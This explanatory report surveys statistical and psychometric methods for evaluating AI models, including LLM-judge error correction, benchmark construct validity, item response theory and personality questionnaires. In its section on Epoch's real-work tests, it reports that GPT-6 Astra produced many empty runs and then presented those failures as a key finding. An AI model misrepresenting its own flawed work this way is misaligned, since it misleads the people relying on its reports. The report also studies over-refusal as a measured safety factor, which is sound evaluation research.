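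Keller and colleagues tested 22 models on GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and the multilingual Global-MMLU Lite. On GPQA-Diamond, the mixed model gave about the same estimates of generalized accuracy as simple averages, but with narrower intervals. The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, for example about the shape of the difficulty curve. Evaluators can check some of these assumptions against the data, but if they are wrong, the intervals may understate the uncertainty.

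The method also shows where the variation comes from. In BIG-Bench Hard, a group of models averaged about 83% on both "Penguins in a Table", word problems about small tables of data, and "Formal Fallacies", where they decided whether an argument was valid. The models were more consistent from run to run on the penguin questions than on the fallacies, but the penguin questions varied more in difficulty. Adding questions would therefore improve the penguin estimate more than adding runs, while the opposite is true for the fallacies.

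The estimated difficulties had little relation to the labels the question writers had assigned. On GPQA-Diamond, the median difficulty was almost the same for questions labelled hard undergraduate, hard graduate and expert level. Chemistry questions, however, were harder for the models than physics or biology questions. NIST suggests that different things may be hard for models than for people, that the writers may have misjudged what people find hard, or both. In either case, an evaluator can't assume that a model that passes the "expert" questions will also pass the ones labelled easier.

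### Tests with very few data points

Some tests of AI agents cost hundreds of dollars per task, so evaluators may have only ten or twenty results of each kind. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes software, developed at Britain's AI Security Institute, that uses hierarchical Bayesian models to analyze such small sets of results.

Bayesian statisticians begin with a prior, a distribution describing which values are plausible before the test, and update it with the results to get a posterior. If an evaluator starts by treating every success rate as equally likely and an agent then succeeds in 6 of 20 attempts, there is about a 74% probability that its true rate is above 25%. This probability is useful when a developer has named 25% as the level at which a capability becomes dangerous. The agent's score of 30% is above that level, but its true rate may well be below it,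 and someone still has to decide whether a 74% probability is enough to act on.

The hierarchical part means that related results inform each other. Suppose an agent succeeds on about 60% of tasks across many categories, then on 9 of 10 tasks in a new category. Taken alone, the new result suggests 90%. A hierarchical model moves it towards 60%, by an amount that depends on how much the categories usually differ. If past variation makes the general average worth ten results, the estimate is

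(9 + 6)/(10 + 10) = 75%.

The same calculation gives 87% for 90 successes in 100 tasks, because the category now has enough data of its own. Statisticians call this partial pooling. It protects against reading too much into a lucky run, but it will underrate an agent that really is unusually good at one thing.

The choice of prior therefore matters a lot. Luettgau and colleagues, for example, compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results on coding (47%) and reasoning (84%). Under their prior, such areas typically differ by only about 0.1 on the logarithmic scale used above, or two to three percentage points near 50%. With 1,257 coding answers and 6,768 reasoning answers, the data outweighed the prior. With only ten of each, the model would have pulled the two estimates close together. Evaluators with little data should try several reasonable priors and report how much the estimates change.

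The same example shows how the choice of target affects a score. A simple average over all answers gives 78%, because most of the questions were about reasoning. The hierarchical model gives about 66%, midway between the scores for the two areas. Luettgau and colleagues prefer the hierarchical figure, but neither is more correct in general. If a company uses the AI model mostly for coding, both figures are too high.

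They also tested four models on GAIA, the benchmark of web searches and file handling, with ten attempts per task. On most tasks a model succeeded either every time or never. A statistical model that gave each task its own success rate fitted these results better than one that did not.

They conclude that two AI models perform equally well if the interval for one lies entirely within the interval for the other. This rule needs caution, because a model with 6 successes in 10 could be far better than one that scores around 50% on a large test, even though the first model's interval, from about 31% to 83%, contains the second's.

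### When the grader makes mistakes

All of these methods assume that the answers are graded correctly. LLM judges make mistakes, and asking them to grade more answers doesn't remove the bias. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe a judge by its sensitivity, the share of correct answers that it accepts, and its specificity, the share of wrong answers that it rejects. If *θ* is the true score,

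judge's score = *θ* × sensitivity + (1 − *θ*) × (1 − specificity).

In the main example, the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%. If the true scores of A and B are 80% and 76%, this judge reports 78% and 75.6% on average, so the gap shrinks from 4 points to 2.4. It underrates models with true scores above 75% and overrates those below.

The formula can be reversed:

corrected score = (judge's score + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1).

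For model A this gives (0.78 − 0.30)/0.60 = 80%, as it should. But evaluators have to estimate the judge's error rates from answers that people have also graded, and dividing by 0.60 magnifies any error in those estimates. With 100 correct and 100 wrong answers graded by people, the standard error of A's corrected score is about 6.5 points. If the same people had graded A's 198 test answers instead, the standard error would have been 2.8 points.

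A judge is more useful when it is accurate and the test is large. Lee and colleagues checked seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers. None of the seven gave a corrected score that beat using the same number of human grades directly, though Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker judges. On AlpacaEval, which is easier to judge, GPT-4.1 mini was good enough to beat using the human grades directly.

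For frontier models, there is also a mathematical limit on how much human grading a judge can save. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate at grading than the tested model is at the task, no unbiased correction can reduce the number of human grades needed by more than half. The proof assumes that people grade a random sample of answers. The limit does not apply when grading is much easier than the task, for instance when a judge can compare an answer with a detailed key. Even a judge that agrees with people on 90% of answers can, in the worst case, be trusted to rank two models only if their true scores differ by more than 20 points. To rank A and B safely, it would have to agree with people on more than 98% of answers.

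Comparing models is especially risky because a judge may grade one model's answers less accurately than another's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points better. Mistral Large, acting as judge, put Gemma 12.7 points behind because it graded Gemma's answers much less accurately than Qwen's. A correction that assumed the judge had the same error rates for both models increased the error, putting Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49. A method that used separate human grades for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at about 15 points.

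*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that taking a majority vote among copies of the same judge helps less than one might hope, because the copies tend to make the same mistakes. Fiedler recommends that evaluators publish the judge's error rates for each model and make weaker claims when those rates are high or differ between models.

### Are the questions a random sample?

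Evaluators who estimate generalized accuracy assume that their questions are a random draw from a wider population, which is seldom true. *Measuring what Matters* found that benchmark builders often took tasks from existing sources without making sure that the tasks were representative. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, is unusually open about the limits of its intervals, which are calculated as if its 225 short scenarios represent a broader range of situations and leave out the effect of rewording the prompts.

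Many benchmark builders deliberately choose questions that current models fail, and this choice can decide which model scores higher. B failed 48 of the 198 questions above, and A answered 21 of those correctly. If both models repeat their answers, a benchmark made from B's failures would give A 44% and B zero. A benchmark made from A's 40 failures would give A zero and B about a third. The choice of questions would reverse the ranking, and neither benchmark's error bars would reflect this.

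A score also depends on the test's mix of topics. If 40% of the questions are about chemistry, and model A gets 65% of those and 90% of the rest right, it scores 80% overall. A company whose own questions are 80% chemistry should expect a score of 70%, which is outside the 95% interval of 74% to 86%. With 10,000 questions in the original mix, the interval would narrow to about 79% to 81%, but the estimate would still be 10 percentage points too high for this company.

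An evaluator who knows how a model will be used can choose more representative questions or adjust the scores. An airline, for example, can draw questions at random from its passengers' real conversations. The methods above then work as intended, at least until passengers start asking about other things. If the evaluator knows only the mix of topics, reweighting the scores by topic corrects for a different mix in the test, but not for other differences between test questions and real ones. A developer of a general-purpose model usually has no known population of questions to sample. It can still report benchmark accuracy without the sampling assumption, but that figure supports claims only about the questions in the test.

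Even a perfect random sample of chemistry exam questions would only show how well a model answers chemistry exam questions. A standard error does not measure construct validity, which here means whether answering those questions well amounts to skill at chemistry.

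## Does a test measure what its name says?

Psychologists faced the problem of construct validity when they began to test for things that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. Political scientists faced it with democracy and ideology. Researchers in both fields draw on measurement theory, which describes how to turn an abstract concept into a number and how to check that the number measures that concept. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that evaluators of AI face the same task, because "reasoning" and "safety" are just as abstract and people disagree about what they mean.

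### Four levels between a word and a score

Wallach and colleagues adapt a four-level framework that the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier published in 2001. The background concept is everything that people mean by a word. The systematized concept is an explicit definition that specifies what evaluators should look for and how to combine what they find. The measurement instrument is whatever produces the numbers, such as test items, instructions for graders and scoring rules. The measurements are the numbers it produces.

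A team that wants to know how much a model stereotypes people could go through the levels like this:

| Level | Example for stereotyping |
|---|---|
| Background concept | Everything people mean by a stereotype, including insults, fixed roles, flattering clichés, and both true and false generalisations |
| Systematized concept | A sentence that ascribes a trait or role to people because they belong to one of six named groups, whether or not it is true on average; the score is the number of such sentences |
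| Measurement instrument | 1,000 prompts about these groups, a guide with examples and counterexamples, trained annotators, and a program that adds up their counts |
| Measurements | 50 such sentences in 1,000 answers |

Evaluators often skip the second level. Wallach and colleagues criticise StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks of stereotyping, for going straight from a loose definition to the instrument. Both rely on crowdworkers, people paid to do small tasks online, who had to use their own ideas of what a stereotype is. They may disagree about whether a generalisation that is true on average, such as "women live longer than men", counts as one.

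Suppose 30 of the 50 sentences in the table are true on average. Annotators who count every generalisation report 50, and annotators who count only false ones report 20. A mixed team reports something in between, depending on who graded which answer. Hiring more annotators would make the figure more stable, but it would still combine counts made under two definitions. If the developer then removes all the false generalisations, measured stereotyping falls by 40% under the first definition and to zero under the second.

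Writing the definition down separates disputes about whether it is right from disputes about whether the annotators and the software followed it. People who can't check the software can still dispute the definition. Someone with a disability might point out, for example, that a definition of demeaning text leaves out calling disabled people "inspirational". An earlier paper, *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2024), gives the example of hate speech, which can mean speech that promotes violence or speech that denies a vulnerable group's basic standing. A model could pass a test for one and fail a test for the other.

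Adopting this framework does not mean giving models the questionnaires that psychologists designed for people, which may measure something different in a machine.

### How often benchmark builders define what they measure

*Measuring what Matters*, the review of 445 benchmarks, shows how common these gaps are. The reviewers started with 46,114 papers from six leading machine learning and language processing conferences from 2018 to 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small language model, screened out papers that did not test what language models can do, which left 522. Twenty-nine experts then checked these by hand and kept 445.

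One expert coded each paper with a detailed questionnaire about what the benchmark was meant to measure, its tasks, its scoring, and the claims its builders made. About 22% of the papers did not define what they set out to measure. Of the definitions given, 48% were contested, as with "harmlessness", so only about 41% of all the benchmarks had a widely accepted definition. A contested definition is still better than none, because readers can see which meaning the builders chose. About 84% of the papers compared models without an uncertainty estimate or statistical test, and 47% offered no evidence that the benchmark was valid. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

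These percentages are approximate. Two experts coded a sample of 46 papers separately, and their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, and those may be better or worse.

The reviewers make eight recommendations and try them out on GSM8K, a popular benchmark of school math word problems. One recommendation concerns contamination, which happens when test questions or close copies end up in a model's training data.

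| Recommendation | How GSM8K does |
|---|---|
| Define the phenomenon | Clear about the task, but does not separate reading comprehension from logical reasoning |
| Measure only the phenomenon | An arithmetic slip can spoil good reasoning; the builders gave their own model a calculator but did not make it part of the benchmark |
| Build a representative set of items | Varied questions that people checked, but no reworded versions |
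| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | All the questions were new |
| Prepare for contamination | No questions held back; models do much worse on new questions of the same kind |
| Use statistics to compare models | Several runs, with standard deviations |
| Analyse the errors | No analysis |
| Justify the benchmark's validity | A comparison with older mathematics tests, but no account of how word problems relate to logical reasoning in general |

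They conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid test of school mathematics. Problems arise when people cite it as a test of logical reasoning.

### Evidence that a test is valid

Nobody has a perfect measure of reasoning to compare a new test with, so researchers collect several kinds of indirect evidence. One kind concerns content validity, the degree to which a test covers the important parts of a concept and nothing else. AIME, an American mathematics contest that many evaluators reuse for AI, bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to handle by hand. A high score is therefore poor evidence that a model can calculate with large numbers.

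Consequential validity concerns what happens when people act on the results. If a developer measures demeaning text to suppress it, the resulting filter may also block a disabled person who wants help writing about abuse they suffered. Predictive validity is how well scores predict something outside the test, such as a model's performance in a job.

Comparing tests with each other gives two further kinds of evidence. A test has convergent validity if its results agree with those of other tests of the same concept, and discriminant validity if they agree less with those of tests of different concepts. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied both ideas to 56 benchmarks, which they sorted under eleven labels such as reasoning, knowledge, bias and refusal. They ran 53 models on all of them, set aside eight benchmarks with unusable rankings, and calculated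 the correlation between the model rankings for each pair of the remaining 48. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are in the same order, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means they are in reverse order.

Correlations between safety benchmarks with the same label (refusal, safety detection or bias) were often close to zero or negative, so a model that comes first on one bias benchmark may do badly on another. The benchmarks could still be good, because bias may consist of several unrelated things. The Apgar score for newborn babies is useful even though it adds up five signs that need not go together. But a company that reports one bias score cannot claim to have measured bias in general.

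The capability benchmarks had the opposite problem. Reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as with each other. Desai and colleagues then hid some of the models' results on individual questions and predicted them in two ways, from a single ability per model or from a separate ability for each benchmark. For a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark, separate abilities improved the predictions by 0.011 on average, on a scale from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect). For two reasoning benchmarks, the improvement was 0.016. A reasoning benchmark was therefore no easier to tell apart from a knowledge benchmark than from another reasoning benchmark.

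Reasoning and knowledge can still be different things even if scores on them rise together. Among children aged four to fourteen, height and vocabulary are closely correlated because both increase with age. Similarly, the open models in this study range from 0.5 billion to 685 billion weights, and larger models tend to be better at most things. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove the effect of general ability. A better test would compare models of similar overall strength.

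Their clearest case of a misleading name is BBQ, a benchmark of social bias. In one question, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and must say who is strong. The correct answer is that the text gives no way to tell. A model may answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias score that companies report for a new model. That score may improve because the model reasons better, even if its biases in other situations have not changed.

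The way a test is built can also affect model rankings more than its subject does. BBQ's gender questions ranked models more like its race questions than like another benchmark's gender questions. Across reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared label. Benchmarks that used an LLM judge produced especially similar rankings, which suggests they partly measure how well a model's style suits the judge.

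### Can any benchmark stand for general ability?

All these checks assume that the concept has limits. In 2021, *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* argued that "general" ability has none, and that no finite benchmark can represent it. The title comes from a children's book in which Sesame Street's Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world. He walks through rooms such as "The Carrot Room" and "The Tall Hall", then opens a door labelled "Everything Else" and finds himself outside.

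The paper argues that any dataset is a selection made by particular people at a particular time, and that in practice they did not base the selection on a theory of the ability being tested. The builders of GLUE, a benchmark of "general language understanding", informally asked colleagues for ideas, received 30 proposals, and narrowed them down mainly on practical grounds such as licences and file formats. All of the tasks were in English. ImageNet's creators described it as an attempt to map the world of objects, but 45% of its pictures came from the United States and about 1% each from China and India. Adding more tasks or data would not solve the problem, so the paper recommends benchmarks for specific, well-defined tasks and other methods, such as error analysis, for broader questions.

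One of its examples is still convincing. In January 2021, Microsoft's model DeBERTa beat the human score on SuperGLUE, GLUE's harder successor, and Microsoft called this a milestone towards general AI. DeBERTa could classify sentences and pick answers out of a text, but it was not built to write or hold a conversation.

Since then, models have become more general than most 2021 benchmarks were designed for, and they have largely solved many harder tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. The same model has helped to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, so the rising scores did accompany real progress. The correlations Desai and colleagues found also suggest that a few capability benchmarks can roughly predict how models rank on many others. The 2021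 paper's conclusion that benchmarks offer no meaningful measure of general capabilities now looks too strong.

A ranking shows which model is better, but not whether it is good enough for a particular job. Once a benchmark is saturated, it no longer ranks the models either. Since "general ability" has no known population of tasks to sample from, evaluators have to check how far a high score carries over to each new use.

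### Does a high score predict good work?

Epoch AI, a research group, has checked its own work this way. Its Epoch Capabilities Index merges many benchmarks into one number. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports overall scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. On software engineering alone, Fable leads 167 to 164, so the overall number hides a difference that would matter to a software company.

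In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (October 2026) gave six models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. They graded the results against the standards they apply to employees. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 each met 65% of the criteria on average, so the two were about as close as their index scores would suggest.

A later round included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models at the top of the index. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models tested met the employee standard.

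A handful of leading models is too small and narrow a sample to estimate the index's predictive validity, because it cannot show how well the index separates weak models from strong ones. Epoch's tasks are also a small sample from one research organisation, and another employer might have lower standards. But the results show that even the best score on the index does not guarantee acceptable work.

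A model that meets 65% of the hand-graded criteria may have met the easy ones, so the score does not mean that it can do 65% of the job. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs returned nothing, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Hong and colleagues would have rejected or sent back every one of the tasks if a person had submitted it. They had removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first try. Removing tasks that models have mastered keeps the average down, so scores from different rounds are hard to compare.

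A stricter measure of real work gives much lower scores. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports results on the Remote Labor Index, in which human graders compare a model's work on freelance projects with a paid professional's. The model succeeds on a project only if its work is at least as good as the professional's. Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8% of projects and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the benchmark was released. A model could meet most of the criteria on every project and still score zero. Whether a benchmark predicts real work therefore depends on the kind of work and on whether partial success has any value.

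### Is prediction enough?

Some evaluators object to this kind of analysis. Wallach and colleagues report hearing that current tests "kind of work" and that everyone uses them. The objection has some force, because Wallach and colleagues admit that there is no definitive answer to how much evidence of validity is enough, and they want evaluators to check again whenever they use a test in a new setting. If a test predicts which model will do a company's work best, the company may not care whether the test measures "reasoning", just as an insurer can set premiums from drivers' ages and past accidents without defining good driving.

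This is mostly right for a company that uses a model for one purpose and has a record of outcomes. The airline with the customer-service assistant could compare test scores with the mistakes its staff later find, and drop any test that doesn't predict them.

But someone has to define the outcome too. An evaluator who wants to predict harm to users must decide what counts as harm, which is the step the objection was meant to avoid. Sometimes there is no outcome to compare the test results with, as when a developer wants to know before release whether a model could help cause a catastrophe that has never happened. In tests of moral reasoning, people disagree about what a good outcome would be.

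Predictions can also stop working when conditions change. Suppose models with higher accuracy on BBQ currently attract fewer complaints about bias, because both improve with general ability. If a developer trains a model on hundreds of similar puzzles, its score will rise, but complaints may not fall. Anyone could have foreseen this by reading the questions, but not from the correlation alone. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, adds that when each research group uses its own unvalidated measure, nobody can compare results between groups or over time.

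Wallach and colleagues recommend matching the amount of checking to what is at stake. A team choosing between two drafts of a chatbot may need only a written definition and an hour of reading test items. A regulator that would let a company release a model based on a "safety" score should also check whether other safety tests give similar results, whether the score merely reflects general ability, and whether it has predicted anything that happened outside the test.

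## What can psychology's tests and experiments show about a model?

Besides the idea of validity, a regulator who doubts a "safety" score can borrow three tools from psychology: statistics that separate a test taker's ability from the difficulty of the questions, questionnaires about personality and attitudes, and experiments that rule out rival explanations of behaviour. Researchers now use all three on AI models. The statistics and experiments work fairly well, but the questionnaires often measure something other than what their names suggest.

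### Item response theory

A percentage score treats every item alike, and evaluators can compare it only with other scores on the same items. Item response theory (IRT), which comes from educational testing, estimates a latent ability instead, an unobserved quantity that researchers infer from a pattern of right and wrong answers. In its two-parameter version, the probability that a model passes an item is

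*P* = σ(*a*(*θ* − *b*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ).

Here *θ* is the model's ability and *b* is the item's difficulty, the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of passing. The item's discrimination, *a*, is how sharply the chance of passing rises around that point. (The simple mixed model that NIST recommends is a close relative that gives every item the same discrimination.)

Suppose two items both have a difficulty of 0, but the first has a discrimination of 1 and the second has a discrimination of 2. A model with an ability of 1 passes the first item 73% of the time and the second 88% of the time. A weaker model with an ability of −1 passes them 27% and 12% of the time. The gap between the models is 46 percentage points on the first item and 76 on the second, so the second item separates the two models much better.

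A computer fits all these numbers to the answers at once, as with the mixed model. The scale has no natural zero, so researchers usually set the average model's ability to 0.

How much an item adds to the estimate of a model's ability depends on how close its difficulty is to the model's level. Statisticians measure this as information, which equals *a*²*P*(1 − *P*). For an item with a difficulty of 0:

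| Model's ability | Chance of passing if *a* = 1 | Information | Chance of passing if *a* = 2 | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | 88% | 0.42 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 99.8% | 0.01 |

An evaluator learns almost nothing from seeing a model pass a test item it was almost certain to pass. An item that distinguishes more sharply between ability levels is more informative than a less sharp one for models whose ability is close to the item's difficulty, but less informative for models far above or below it.

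The standard error of an ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information. Twenty-five items at the model's own level, each with a discrimination of 1, give a standard error of 0.4. Twenty-five items that are three points too easy give 0.94, and it would take about 138 of them to match the precision of the first set. Saturated benchmarks also give imprecise estimates because their items are too easy for the models being tested.

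An adaptive test uses this by choosing each item based on the answers so far, giving a harder item after a correct answer and an easier one after a wrong answer. Two models can then take different items and still have their abilities estimated on the same scale.

IRT can also reveal mistakes in an answer key. Strong models should pass an item more often than weak ones, so if they fail it more often, the key may be wrong. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) searched for this pattern in about 21,000 items from seven benchmarks, using answers from 114 models. In one of the items it found, the reference answer is that Japanese etiquette expects women to take the lead in business meetings. Leaving aside items with no single best answer, 95% of the 200 most suspicious ones had a wrong key. That figure may be too high, because disagreement with strong models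 was used both to flag items and to confirm the errors. GPT-5.4 made the final decision on each item after weighing the opinions of several strong models. A person would still need to read the suspicious items, but reading 200 takes far less time than reading 21,000.

### Why there is no single safety ability

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, collected answers from 192 models on eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items and applied the two-parameter formula to them. They counted a response as correct if the benchmark rewards it. Five of the benchmarks reward refusing harmful requests. OR-Bench-Hard rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful, TruthfulQA rewards true answers, and Health-ORSC concerns harm that depends on context.

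They estimated a separate ability for each benchmark, then used factor analysis on the 134 models with complete results. Factor analysis is a method for finding a small number of hidden quantities, called factors, that could have produced the correlations between tests. If two benchmarks depend on a single factor with strengths of 0.9 and 0.8, for example, their results should correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The researcher adds factors until the predicted correlations are close enough to the real ones.

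One factor explained 47% of the variance in the models' abilities, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues chose three and named them:

- **Refusal strictness** covers three of the tests of harmful requests and, in the opposite direction, OR-Bench-Hard. The abilities on two of those tests, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, correlate at 0.89 with each other and at about −0.7 with OR-Bench-Hard. Models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones.
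- **Truthfulness** covers TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer, and is almost unrelated to refusal strictness.
- **Contextual harm** covers Health-ORSC and AdvBench, and correlates at 0.65 with refusal strictness.

Averaging such tests can give the wrong model the higher score. On just the five benchmarks of harmful requests and OR-Bench-Hard, which contains harmless ones, a model that refuses everything scores 100% on the first five and zero on OR-Bench-Hard, for an average of 83%. A model that refuses 80% of the harmful requests and answers 90% of the harmless ones averages 82%, although most people would rather use it. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recommend reporting the abilities separately and justifying the weights in any combined score.

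The names of the factors are less certain than the conclusion that there are several. Do-Not-Answer and AdvBench are supposed to test refusal, but neither grouped with the other refusal tests. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only two of the eight tests that score answers by searching for set phrases, so the "contextual harm" factor may partly reflect the scoring method. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that they have not validated the factors as constructs and cannot settle whether there are two or three.

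They also used IRT to shorten the tests. Three sets of 25 items, one for each factor, ranked new models much as the full tests did, with correlations of 0.94, 0.83 and 0.89. The correlations for random sets of 25 were 0.90, 0.67 and 0.87, so careful selection helped a lot only for truthfulness. Adaptive tests of about ten items estimated scores on three of the benchmarks with 18–34% less error than ten random items. With 50 items, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. A developer could use such short tests to check a model every week during training, but the tests can only reproduce the result of the full benchmark, including its faults.

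Estimates of an item's discrimination are also unstable in studies of AI, which have many items and few models, whereas human tests often have thousands of test takers. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues divided their models into two halves and picked the 25 HarmBench items with the highest estimated discrimination in one half. In the other half, those items kept only 38% of their estimated discrimination. Adding a prior that makes extreme values unlikely raised this to 76%.

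### Do the numbers hold in other languages?

A short test that works in English may not work in translation. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) fitted separate IRT models to 11 language versions of the mathematics benchmark MGSM and to seven versions of the broader Global MMLU. About 100 AI models, all with fewer than 20 billion weights, took each benchmark.

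The difficulty rankings of the mathematics problems carried over moderately well between languages, with an average correlation of 0.50 and a range from 0.72 for German and Russian to 0.19 for French and Telugu. Discrimination hardly carried over, with an average correlation of about 0.10. Noisy estimates probably don't explain this, because splitting the models into two halves gave similar values within the same language.

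Dhar and colleagues found that particular items became harder or easier in translation, even after adjusting for how hard each language is for models overall. A language's overall difficulty would not change the order of the items, but only some mathematics problems kept nearly the same difficulty rank in all 11 languages, while others moved across most of the range. Evaluators who select items for how well they separate stronger from weaker models in English should therefore check each item again in every other language.

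### One scale for many benchmarks

Epoch AI uses the same formula for its Epoch Capabilities Index, but applies it to whole benchmarks instead of single items. The predicted score of a model with capability *C* on a benchmark with difficulty *D* and slope *α* is

score = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*)).

The index combines 41 benchmarks, and few models have been tested on all of them. Models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to place the benchmarks on a common scale. Suppose an old model with a capability of 130 scores 27% on a benchmark with a slope of 0.1. The formula then puts the benchmark's difficulty at 140. If a new model scores 73% on the same benchmark, its capability is 150, even if it hasn't been tested on the easier benchmarks used for the old model. Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together and reports a range of plausible values for each model.

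The slope corresponds to discrimination. Two of Epoch's benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. To raise its score from 20% to 80%, a model needs to gain about 35 points of capability on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore separates models with capabilities near 145 more clearly, while WeirdML separates models over a wider range.

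The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and scores every other model relative to them. Giving each model a single number also treats ability as roughly one thing, and Epoch warns that a specialised model may get a low index even if it is very capable in its field. Using a single number is more reasonable for capabilities, where scores tend to rise together, than for the safety benchmarks above.

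The numbers 130 and 150 have meaning only within the set of models. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) object in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* that a population of models is an unstable reference point because models improve so quickly. They propose to define an item's level by the share of the world's population that could solve it. On a base-10 scale, an item that one person in 100 can solve is at level 2, and an item that one in 1,000 can solve is at level 3. This would be easier to interpret, but nobody has tested a random sample of humanity. Romero and colleagues use a language model to extrapolate from school tests and other samples, so the scale depends on how accurately that model extrapolates.

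### The case for questionnaires

The test items discussed so far have a right answer, or at least a rewarded one. Psychologists also use questionnaires on which people rate how well a statement describes them. These are short and inexpensive to run, and many have decades of research behind them. If they worked on models, a developer could learn from a few hundred multiple-choice answers what might otherwise take thousands of realistic conversations to find out.

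In *MindShift*, Vasiliuk, Abdullaeva and colleagues (2025) tested models with the MMPI-2, an inventory of 567 true-or-false statements about personality and mental health. They gave the models short descriptions of 100 personas, then added a trait such as pessimism or obsessive thinking. If the scales work, a pessimistic persona should score higher on depression than the same persona without that trait. In large models trained to follow instructions, strong versions of a trait moved the score in the expected direction 98–100% of the time.

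They also calculated Cronbach's alpha, a measure with a maximum of 1 that shows how strongly the answers to a scale's items correlate. Most values were around 0.8, about the same as for people. The MMPI-2 has built-in checks for careless answers, and these flagged a model that had answered "true" to 96% of the statements.

Vasiliuk and colleagues conclude that the inventory is valid for language models. Their results show that models understand the statements and can answer consistently as an assigned character, but an actor could do the same, and nobody would take the answers as a description of the actor. To learn about the model itself, researchers have to give it the inventory without assigning a character, and check whether the answers mean what they would mean for a person.

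High consistency doesn't show that a model's questionnaire answers are valid. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) audited 37 models as survey respondents and included a simple statistical baseline with no language model. It concludes that Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of consistency, is more informative about the questionnaire than about whether a real respondent filled it in.

### Answers that follow the scale

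*Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) explains how a questionnaire can look reliable without measuring a trait. Personality scales often mix forward and reverse items, such as "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool" for neuroticism. An anxious person agrees with the first and disagrees with the second, but a respondent who simply prefers high numbers agrees with both.

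On a scale from 1 to 5, with 3 in the middle, the two averages separate the trait from the bias:

trait = 3 + (forward average − reverse average)/2

bias = (forward average + reverse average)/2 − 3.

| Respondent | Forward average | Reverse average | Trait | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An anxious person | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| A model that prefers high numbers | 4 | 4 | 3 | +1 |

With forward items alone, both respondents would get a neuroticism score of 4.

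Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item inventory of the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) to 56 models and compared the answers with those of 20,993 people. They asked each question in a new conversation. If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those with high forward averages should have low reverse averages, and the correlation between the two should be negative. If they differ mainly in bias, it should be positive. For neuroticism it was −0.82 in people and +0.68 in models. With *r* for this correlation, the share of the variation that comes from bias is

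(1 + *r*)/2,

which gives 9% for people and 84% for models. Across the five traits, bias accounted for 9–16% of the variation between people and 81–90% of the variation between models.

These percentages describe differences between respondents, so if every model were equally agreeable, bias could explain all the differences even though the agreeableness was real. But the models' trait estimates were mostly near the middle of the scale, so there is little sign of a strong shared personality either.

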